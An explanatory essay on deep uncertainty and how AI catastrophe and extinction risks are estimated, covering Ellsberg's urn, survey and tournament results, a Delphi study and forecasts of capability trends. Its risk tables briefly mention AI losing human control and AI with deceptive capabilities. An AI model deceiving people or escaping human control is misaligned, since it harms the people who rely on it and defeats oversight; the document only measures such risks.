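# Deep uncertainty about AI risks and methods for analysing uncertainties that interact

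## What deep uncertainty means

Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the relevant system works, how likely its possible futures are, or how good or bad those futures would be. The term comes from policy analysis, where researchers use it for long-range problems such as climate change. Writers on artificial intelligence have adopted it because the harms that worry them most have no track record and there is no agreed account of how those harms would come about. Ordinary risk analysis begins with a list of outcomes and a probability for each. If AI risks are deeply uncertain, analysts may have neither.

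### Knight's distinction and Ellsberg's urn

The idea has its roots in economics. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserved "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics. Suppose that one house in 500 burns down each year and that an insurer covers 10,000 houses. If the fires are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 20 claims a year, and will seldom see fewer than 11 or more than 29. The insurer can therefore set a premium without knowing which houses will burn. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations so nearly unique that nobody can assemble a group of similar instances. For example, a manufacturer wondering whether the public will want a new product has no earlier launches of that product to use as evidence.

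Knight did not think the distinction changed how a person acts in a single case. He wrote that someone facing a one-off decision expresses an opinion as a proportion of successes in repeated trials, then treats it like any other probability. Later theorists, above all the statistician Leonard Savage, developed this into a system. They showed that if a person's choices between bets obey certain rules, an observer can work out that person's probabilities from the choices. Because this applies even to events with no statistics behind them, their view treats all uncertainty as risk.

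Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) offered a counterexample. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black and yellow in a proportion that the player does not know. Before drawing one ball, the player chooses between winning $100 if it is red and winning $100 if it is black. The player then makes a second choice about the same urn, between $100 if the ball is red or yellow and $100 if it is black or yellow.

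Many people choose red over black, and then "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". Both choices seem sensible because the player knows the odds of each chosen bet (30 in 90 and 60 in 90), but no single set of probabilities is consistent with both. If R, B and Y are the player's probabilities for the three colours, the first choice means R > B. The second means B + Y > R + Y, so B > R. The player's taste for money doesn't explain the pattern either, because every bet has the same two payoffs, $100 and nothing.

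The choices break Savage's sure-thing principle. In each pair, a yellow ball pays the same whichever bet the player takes, so the yellow balls should not affect the choice. The choices may simply be mistakes. Ellsberg reports that the economist Paul Samuelson kept to the rule and that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa thought people who broke it needed more training. But other sophisticated people, including Savage when Ellsberg last tested him, reconsidered their choices and stood by them. This is weak evidence about people in general, because Ellsberg collected most of the answers informally, and he himself called for controlled experiments. The answers do show that the rule is not obvious even to those who know it best. They also contradict Knight, who had imagined a very similar urn and supposed that a player who didn't know the mix of colours would have to treat them as equally likely.

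### A set of probabilities

Ellsberg's explanation was that people consider the quality of their information as well as the likelihoods it suggests. He called poor quality "ambiguity". The player at the urn knows that the chance of red is exactly 1/3, but the chance of black could be any number λ from 0 to 2/3, with yellow taking the remainder. A set of probabilities represents this knowledge by keeping every distribution (1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ) that the evidence allows, whereas the usual method picks one.

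Each bet now has a range of expected winnings.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Lowest expected winnings | Highest expected winnings | With a quarter of the weight on the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | $33.33 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | $0 | $66.67 | $25.00 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $33.33 | $100 | $58.33 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | $66.67 | $66.67 | $66.67 |

A player who compares the lowest figures picks red and then "black or yellow", which is the common pattern. Players can also make these choices without considering only the worst case. Ellsberg found that many people act as if the worst outcome were somewhat more likely than their best estimate implies. The last column illustrates this by giving three quarters of the weight to the best estimate, an even split of black and yellow, and one quarter to the worst case. The value of betting on black is then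 0.75 × $33.33 + 0.25 × $0 = $25, and the bets rank in the same order as they do by their lowest figures.

The urn's rules fix the set's limits at 0 and 2/3, but in a real problem somebody has to judge where the limits lie, and a set wide enough to include every distribution gives no basis for choosing. Ellsberg also granted that a person can often weigh the distributions against each other, for example by considering whether the experimenter rigged the urn, and arrive at a single composite. But he argued that the person can still ask how much confidence to place in it.

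### The definition of 2003

Knight and Ellsberg both focused on probabilities. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the research institute RAND, defines deep uncertainty more broadly. Its definition covers cases where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the model that links the driving forces to the outcomes, the probability distributions for the model's uncertain quantities, or the value of the outcomes.

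Their example of a dispute over the model concerns World3, the computer simulation behind the *Limits to Growth* study of the early 1970s. World3 tracked population, industry, food, resources and pollution with 149 equations and tables, and its runs tended to end in collapse. Economists objected that it had no prices. When a resource runs short, its price rises and people use less of it or find a substitute, so the collapse may never come. Other critics said that a modeller using World3 in the late nineteenth century would have forecast a similar disaster for the twentieth, since nobody then could foresee the later jump in crop yields. Running World3 more often could not settle this argument, which was about which relationships belong in the model. A model of the next hundred years also can't be tested against new outcomes every day, as a weather model can.

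People who agree on a model may still lack the probabilities it requires. Climate analysts, for instance, need a distribution for how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases and another for the damage that follows. The standard procedure weights each future by its likelihood and averages the results. Lempert and colleagues accept this for short-term problems with a solid basis for the numbers. Over the long term, they argue, a single invention or political upheaval could outweigh everything else, and asking experts for its likelihood does not help much because experts consistently underestimate how often they will be surprised. Lempert and colleagues still use probabilities, but they ask how different the assumed numbers would have to be to change the conclusion. They also suggest using a computer to examine a whole range of plausible distributions, which applies Ellsberg's idea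 of a set of distributions.

People can still disagree about how to value outcomes after both of these problems are resolved. If a dam is certain to double a region's income and flood a valley, every party can accept that forecast and still rank the outcomes differently. For this reason, Lempert and colleagues scored the futures in their study on four measures of success instead of one.

### Levels of uncertainty

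*Deep uncertainty* (Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, 2013) sets out five levels of uncertainty between complete certainty and total ignorance. The examples here are about forecasting airline passenger numbers.

| Level | What the analyst can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Admit some doubt without measuring it | Next month's passengers, give or take a little |
| 2 | Attach probabilities to the futures | A forecast with a confidence interval |
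| 3 | Rank the futures by likelihood, without numbers | Three growth scenarios, from likeliest to least likely |
| 4 | List the futures without ranking them | The same scenarios, in no defensible order |
| 5 | Say only that the future is unknown | A shock that is on nobody's list |

Walker and colleagues count Levels 4 and 5 as deep uncertainty. They assign the words "cannot agree" in the 2003 definition to Level 4 and "do not know" to Level 5. This division is too simple, because by their own description a lone analyst with too little data to rank the futures is also at Level 4. The scale also has no obvious place for Ellsberg's urn, where the player cannot say whether black or yellow is more likely but knows that neither has a probability above 2/3. Partial knowledge of this sort is common, and a set of probabilities describes it better than a level does.

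### Four things that deep uncertainty is not

Chance variation remains even when a person knows the odds exactly. Someone who has watched a thousand rolls of a fair die still cannot predict the next one. Learning can reduce uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, and Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that uncertainty about advanced AI is largely of this second kind. There is little historical data, and outside researchers often cannot examine a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Developers also lack a blueprint of the system's logic, because they use an automatic procedure to fit the weights to data instead of designing each part. Touzet and colleagues expect this ignorance to last as long as developers build AI in the present way.

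Most uncertainty is not deep. A factory manager who does not know the defect rate can inspect 1,000 parts, find 20 bad ones, and estimate the rate at 2%, give or take about one percentage point. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) lists the everyday sources of such uncertainty as missing data, measurement error and unreliable informants. Better data helps with all of them, but it helps much less when people disagree about what the data are relevant to. Ellsberg noted that ambiguity can stay high even with plenty of information if the evidence conflicts or its relevance is in question.

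In the 2003 wording, "cannot agree" is better read as meaning that the parties share no method that would settle the matter. Taken literally, it would mean that one stubborn participant could make any question deeply uncertain. Two people who disagree about whether a coin is fair can toss it a thousand times, so their disagreement does not make the question deeply uncertain. The builders and critics of World3 had no such method. Kwakkel, in *Managing deep uncertainty*, attributes deep uncertainty partly to this sort of gap, in which stakeholders differ on what the system is and which problem needs solving, and partly to limits on how far anyone can predict a complex, changing system.

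Unawareness means that nobody has thought of some of the possible outcomes. Knight mentioned it almost in passing, describing events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement. A person can give a probability to "something that is not on my list", but cannot divide that probability among the missing outcomes. Unawareness often accompanies deep uncertainty, but the two are different, because parties with a complete list of outcomes can still disagree about the model.

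The economists John Kay and Mervyn King use a related term, "radical uncertainty". *Radical Uncertainty and Artificial Intelligence* (Bun, 2023), a commentary on policy in New Zealand, describes it as uncertainty in which outcomes and their probabilities are unknowable as well as unknown, and calls it the most significant challenge that AI poses to policymakers there. One of Bun's examples is the disputed arrival date of artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do any intellectual task that a human can. This is a weak example because everyone in the dispute can identify the outcome and they disagree only about when it will come. The unforeseen social effects that Bun also mentions fit the term much better.

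### Three questions about AI

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose system that is among the most capable of its time. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. For example, it might search the web, write a program and run it without a person approving each step.

Predicting a new frontier system's score on a known benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed marking scheme, is a Level 2 problem because none of the three parts of the definition applies. The parties agree on how answers turn into a score and on which scores are higher, earlier systems' results give a basis for a forecast, and anyone who doubts the forecast can run the test. The score will still vary somewhat by chance. A system that gets 80% of such questions right in the long run will usually score between 74% and 86% on a test of 200.

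Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model rather than its output, since harm also depends on who uses the system, against which targets, and how.

The model part of the definition applies to the chance that AI helps to cause a catastrophe in a given year, because published scenarios tend to cover one domain, such as cyberattacks, and usually leave out links in the chain from the source of danger to the harm. The probability part also applies, because there is no record of such catastrophes from which to estimate it, and researchers dispute whether anyone should state a number at all. The value part causes less difficulty because hardly anyone wants a catastrophe, though people may disagree about how many deaths make one or how much safety is worth paying for. Unawareness adds to the difficulty, since there may be routes to disaster that nobody has thought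 of.

A set of probabilities can still help with a decision. Suppose, for illustration, that informed people put the yearly chance, p, of losing 1,000 units anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50. A safeguard that costs 1 unit a year would halve that chance, saving 500 × p units a year on average. The average saving exceeds the cost when p is above 1 in 500. The range includes values above and below 1 in 500, so these people can't decide whether to buy the safeguard by averages alone. They may prefer a robust policy, one that performs acceptably across the whole range. If the range were instead 1 in 100 to 1 in 50, the average saving would exceed the cost at every value of p, so they could agree to buy the safeguard without agreeing on p.

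The value of a society run largely by AI meets every part of the definition. No tested model describes such a society, and no record exists from which to estimate the probabilities of the forms it might take. Even with a perfect forecast, people would disagree about which outcomes are good. If people became richer and healthier than they are today but decided very little for themselves, some would call that a success and others a defeat. Similar disagreements already exist on a smaller scale. Bun holds that AI policy in New Zealand must honour the principles of partnership, participation and protection in the Treaty of Waitangi, the country's founding document. Someone who judges AI by those principles may rank the same system quite differently from someone who judges it by economic growth, and better forecasting would not resolve that difference.

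## Whether catastrophic AI risks can be given probabilities

People often estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, although there are no past cases to count. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the chance, but that 10% did not seem unreasonable to him. Researchers disagree about whether such estimates should influence what governments do.

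### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base policy on forecasts of existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or some similarly permanent ruin. Their reason is that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification. They do not object to academic forecasts, and they largely accept that people can, in principle, give probabilities to unique events. A forecaster could justify a number by pointing to similar past cases, a tested theory, or a record of good judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three are missing here, and that any model would also have to allow for possibilities that nobody has listed.

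Statisticians call a group of similar past cases, like the houses covered by Knight's insurer, a reference class. Forecasters of AI extinction have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The choice of class can also determine the answer. If an event has not happened in n past cases, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that it will happen in the next one at 1/(n + 2). That chance is 1 in 4 if the class is the two great economic transformations, farming and industry, but 1 in 1,002 if it is a thousand assorted inventions.

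Every forecast has this problem to some degree. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, points out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but also belonged to wider classes, such as failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the difference is one of degree. Past cases are still some guide. Most technologies do not destroy the world, so a forecaster should start from a low probability. But past cases don't show how much to raise it to account for what is unusual about AI, and most of the argument is about that adjustment. The historical record would also look safe even if the risk of extinction had been high, because nobody would have survived an extinction to record it.

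A tested theory can help analysts estimate the probability of an event that nobody has observed. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help physicists estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Together, the two results give a probability of catastrophe. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers predict the computing needs of human-level AI by assuming that they match those of the human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this method much less reliable than asteroid physics, and it does not address loss of control. An analyst can instead divide a catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each, as the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did when he multiplied six probabilities. Critics can then dispute a particular step, though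 the estimates are still judgements.

Analysts must also allow for the chance that their model is wrong or leaves something out. Suppose a model gives a risk of 1 in a million, but the analyst thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case the risk would be 1 in 10. The overall risk is then about 1 in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the analyst's guess about the model.

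One objection is that a forecaster can estimate the total probability of AI extinction without listing every route to it, as life insurers predict deaths without listing every cause. Insurers can do this because they have records of past deaths, while a forecaster of AI extinction has only judgement to go on. An incomplete list of routes is not a reason to raise the estimate either, because there may be unforeseen protections as well as unforeseen dangers.

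### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians treat a probability as a measure of how strongly a person believes something, to be revised as evidence comes in. One of their replies, which draws on Savage's theory, is that any choice implies odds. The safeguard discussed earlier pays for itself on average only if the yearly chance of disaster exceeds 1 in 500. A government that rejects it to save money is acting as if the chance were lower, even if no official has named a figure. On this view, a government that refuses to estimate the probability still relies on one that nobody can examine.

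This argument is weaker than it may seem. The refusal implies only that the chance is below 1 in 500, so it could be 1 in 501 or zero. The government may also have refused for another reason, such as a law against the safeguard. And many players at Ellsberg's urn made choices that fit no single set of probabilities. Masrani, in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, offers a way of deciding without expected values, in which people propose options, criticise them and choose the one that best survives the criticism. A Bayesian could still work out what odds would justify the chosen option, but this would not make those odds accurate.

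The blogger Scott Alexander (2024) defends the numbers on other grounds. He argues in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that they are clearer than words. "Very unlikely" could describe both the chance of reaching Pluto by 2050 and the chance of reaching the Andromeda galaxy, even though reaching Andromeda would require new physics. A space agency might plan differently for a 5% chance of reaching Mars than for a 25% chance, but "unlikely" covers both.

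An example from Narayanan and Kapoor supports him, although they use it to argue against such numbers. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. If Khan had said only that the risk was low, nobody would have noticed how far apart they were. A rough number can be criticised in a way that a vague word can't. The example also shows, as they intended, that two people can read the same number very differently.

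Alexander denies that a probability has to convey how much information lies behind it. He is right for a single toss of a coin, since a fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads. But the chance of two heads in a row is 1 in 4 for the fair coin and 1 in 3 for the other, if every degree of bias is equally likely. After ten heads in a row, the chance of heads on the next toss is still 50% for the fair coin but 11 in 12 for the other. A policymaker who expects to learn more before deciding therefore needs to know how firm a probability is, which Alexander says anyone can find out by asking.

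Alexander also writes that a person who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. That figure depends on how the person divides up the possibilities. Someone who treated three outcomes (destruction, lesser harm and no harm) as equally likely would give destruction a probability of one third. The exact figure matters little to Alexander's argument, which is that nobody is so ignorant. People know that the world has lasted a long time and that some writers have described ways in which AI might end it, and they can use a number to express how they weigh the two.

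### What a forecasting record shows

Alexander also appeals to the success of skilled forecasters. Forecasters are calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. A team called Samotsvety wins forecasting contests by giving probabilities such as 17% for events like Joe Biden being impeached. Alexander argues that an oil trader would do better over the long run using the team's numbers than random ones. Political forecasters have no precise theory to calculate from, so their success is evidence that informed judgement can be accurate without one.

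Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Good forecasters can also tell likely events from unlikely ones, but they have shown this mostly on questions that resolve soon, where they get feedback and have relevant evidence such as opinion polls. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this skill carries over to forecasting human extinction from AI. An excellent record on elections, for example, would give nobody a reason to believe the same forecaster's prediction that aliens will land within a year.

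They also argue that scores can't expose a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true chance of every event they forecast, with chances spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One reports these chances exactly, while the other never goes below 1% and so reports a one-in-a-million chance as 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better.

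These figures are too pessimistic. They apply when the two people forecast different events, so that luck in the events hides the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events with probabilities below 1%, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough. An examiner who asks only about rare events needs far fewer. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If the forecasts were right, the chance of this would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so the examiner has good reason to suspect that the forecaster exaggerates the risks. The examiner would still not know whether a forecaster who passed this test on politics and finance could be trusted on AI.

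The outcome will not settle the matter either. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim must be open to disproof. A ten-year forecast of extinction barely meets this standard, because nobody would be left to check it if extinction happened, and survival would be only weak evidence between very different forecasts. A 10% risk of extinction implies a 90% chance of survival, and a 0.1% risk implies a 99.9% chance, so survival would favour the lower forecast by only 1.11 to 1.

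Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published probabilities are too high, partly because people who believe AI will change the world are drawn to AI research, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They add that one common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls an event impossible and then sees it happen, so unsure forecasters have a reason to report a figure near the top of their range. This last argument is weak, because a forecaster who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 2% or one in a million does best under that rule by reporting the average, about 1%, which is also the right figure for a bet.

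They set aside possible reasons for underestimating the risk because, they argue, people who call for restrictions carry the burden of proof. That political principle about who must justify themselves has no bearing on which estimate is more accurate. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but this judgement is no better supported by past cases than the forecasts they reject.

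### What AI researchers answered

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the largest surveys on the question. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote in October 2023 to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Each participant received one of three questions about extinction at random.

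| Question: what probability do you put on... | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| human inability to control future advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

In each row the mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high answers. The second row is also hard to reconcile with the first. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction by all routes combined. Yet the group that considered only loss of control gave a higher mean and twice the median. The means differed by 3.2 percentage points, and with samples of this size, chance would seldom produce a gap above about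 2.3. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

A fourth question produced lower answers. Grace and colleagues asked participants to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%. This broad category should have received at least as much probability as extinction or disempowerment did in the other questions, but people may give less to each extreme when they have to divide a fixed total.

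Other changes of wording have had far larger effects. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were much lower when participants saw the odds of some other unlikely events before answering. AI researchers may give more consistent estimates because they work with numbers, but nobody gave them that version of the question.

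The choice of respondents matters too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 paper, reports the answers of a Harvard audience who had chosen to attend an event on the subject. Their mean answer to an adapted version of the first question in the table was 50.5% before the event. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and obtained a mean of 18% and a median of 10% from 1,489 answers, according to the Czech site Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The higher median may reflect a change of opinion, but in 2023 a change of wording alone produced a difference of the same size.

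### A tournament and a Delphi study

Surveys collect quick answers. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to obtain more considered ones in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of late 2022. Over several months, AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong records on short-term questions, estimated the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 and tried to change each other's minds. Because nobody can wait until 2100 for the result, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. They also paid people for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor report these estimates:

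| Group | Lowest quarter at or below | Median | Highest quarter at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median was about eight times that of the superforecasters. The organisers wrote that few people changed their minds, and the participants' written reasons contained little that could have persuaded them to. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, most participants speculated rather than using quantitative models. One suggested that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run better. Narayanan and Kapoor would favour the superforecasters' numbers, if any, because trained forecasters have outperformed subject experts in other fields. But this preference assumes that skill on short-term questions carries over to forecasting extinction, which they have argued nobody can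 show.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The MIT-led team recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts who considered themselves knowledgeable about it divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies add no new safeguards, and once assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The figures below are the average probabilities they gave to the top level, "catastrophic", for four of the risks.

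| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had an estimated chance of at least 10% of causing a catastrophe. With them, five stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. These estimates are much higher than the tournament's, but they describe a much milder event. A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output. The tournament's definition of catastrophe required about 800 million deaths, and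 Saeri and colleagues note that its estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

The effect of safeguards is also uncertain. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic" efforts short, so experts may have imagined different policies. They say their panel may be unusually worried, because many members volunteered and each rated only risks in their own field. They also warn against combining the 24 figures into a probability that at least one catastrophe will occur, because the risks are probably linked.

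### Comparing the methods

In a 2020 paper in the journal *Futures*, Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed methods for quantifying existential hazards. They judged each method by its rigour, how it handles uncertainty, whether researchers with few resources can use it, and its value for communication and policy. They concluded that no method is best for every purpose, and complained that writers on existential risk often repeat numbers from poor applications of a method when better ones are available.

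Extrapolation, as astronomers use it for asteroids, is the most rigorous method discussed here, but it requires a long record and a stable physical process. A survey is cheap and yields a headline figure, but it doesn't record the reasons behind the answers. Tournaments and Delphi studies take months and record those reasons, so a reader can see how much evidence supports a number. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar view, praising the tournament for its transparency and advising policymakers to ignore bare averages from surveys. The Delphi study has a further advantage for policy, because comparing its two conditions shows how much difference participants expect action to make, which a single probability of doom cannot show.

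### Deep uncertainty or disagreement

A question can draw a wide spread of answers without being deeply uncertain. Some of the spread comes from the wording and the choice of respondents, and better surveys could reduce it. If people disagreed only because some had not heard the others' evidence, months of paid argument should have brought them closer together. The tournament's participants argued for months and hardly changed their answers, which suggests that they share no method for settling the question. They might also have been stubborn, but it would be harder to stay stubborn if a decisive test existed.

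Even if forecasters agreed, the uncertainty could still be deep. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 language models from 33 developers the first AI Impacts question. Language models learn from overlapping collections of human writing, which include the published estimates, so any agreement among them adds little evidence about extinction. Human forecasters can also copy one another. Narayanan and Kapoor expect future forecasters to start from the tournament's published medians, which could narrow the range of estimates without anyone learning anything new about AI.

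The remaining disagreement matters more for some decisions than for others. Suppose a safeguard is worth adopting if the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is above 0.1%. At least three quarters of the tournament's AI experts and at least half of its superforecasters gave estimates above that level, so at least half of each group could support the safeguard. If the threshold were 2%, at least half of the experts' estimates would be above it and at least three quarters of the superforecasters' would be below it, so the two groups would want opposite policies.

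## What can and cannot be predicted about AI systems

Many forecasts about AI concern events less extreme than extinction, and enough of them can now be checked to show where prediction works. Broad trends, such as the growth of computing power, have been fairly regular, but forecasters have often misjudged when systems would acquire a particular ability. Researchers know even less about how a given system will behave in untested situations, or what will happen once millions of people use it.

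### Aggregate trends

The most regular trend links the scale of a language model's training to its average error. The model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its "loss" measures how bad its predictions are. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that loss fell along a smooth curve as the scale of training increased. Loss was roughly proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the amount of computing, so ten times the computing multiplied the loss by about 0.89. A developer can fit this curve to small, cheap models and estimate the loss of a large one before paying to train it, but can't tell from that estimate what the large model will be able to do.

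Trends in ability are harder to extrapolate. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the system completes at a given success rate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports that horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019. But METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. A horizon of 1.5 hours in late April would grow to about 3.4 hours by the end of the year at the slower rate and about 11 hours at the faster one, so a forecaster who extends the trend still has to choose which rate to use.

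The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which matches the slower rate almost exactly, and the median member of the public predicted 3. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The longest horizon had therefore passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the experts' within three weeks of the survey opening, with more than seven months of the year left.

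The same model also reached the limit of METR's test. Its horizon at 50% success was at least 16 hours, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Older tests have reached their limits too. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to human experts' 90%. Later models clustered in the high 80s, so the exam hardly distinguished them. Sarma and colleagues add that developers train their models towards well-known tests, and that test questions leak into training data, so a rising score can also overstate progress.

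The RAND review rates trends in computing power and investment as highly robust signals, the continuation of scaling laws as a medium signal, and predictions of specific dates as weak signals. The ratings describe how consistent and independent the evidence is, not how accurate it has proved. RAND discloses that language models drafted most of the text. The researchers directed and revised the work and corrected errors, including references to papers that did not exist. The review is therefore a useful guide to other people's studies, but its ratings are not new measurements.

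### Abrupt abilities and the metric argument

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out that a model's abilities can change suddenly even while its loss falls smoothly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. Wei and colleagues collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

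Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule creates many of these jumps. For example, if a task needs ten correct steps and the chance of getting each step right is independently p, the chance of success is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | almost 0 |
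| 0.8 | 11% | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |

A model whose chance of getting each step right rises steadily from 0.8 to 0.99 goes from failing most ten-step tasks to passing nearly all of them. At 0.5, it would probably score zero on a test of 100 ten-step problems, the same as a model that had learned nothing. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic to give credit for partly correct answers, the improvement looked gradual. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

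Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation and thought it incomplete, because some jumps occur on tasks that require only one choice. Even where the explanation is correct, the jump matters to users, because a program with nine good lines and one fatal error doesn't run, and an attacker who completes nine of the ten steps in a break-in may gain nothing.

The argument gives forecasters something to extrapolate, the success rate on each step, provided they identify the right steps before the jump. Small errors in that rate have large effects on long tasks. If the forecast is 99% per step, give or take half a percentage point, the success rate on a 100-step task could be anywhere from 22% to 61%. The calculation also assumes that all steps are equally likely to succeed and independent of one another, which isn't true of real tasks. If a system were equally likely to fail in every hour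 of work, its horizon at 80% success would be about a third of its horizon at 50%. For Mythos, that implies an 80% horizon of at least 5 hours, but METR measured about 3. A likely reason is that some short tasks contain a step the system can't do at all, though the comparison is uncertain because the 50% figure is at the edge of what METR can measure.

### Forecasts of abilities and how they turned out

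The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included questions about near-term events as well as extinction, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts in the relevant field 8.6%. Across that question and three about AI test scores, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

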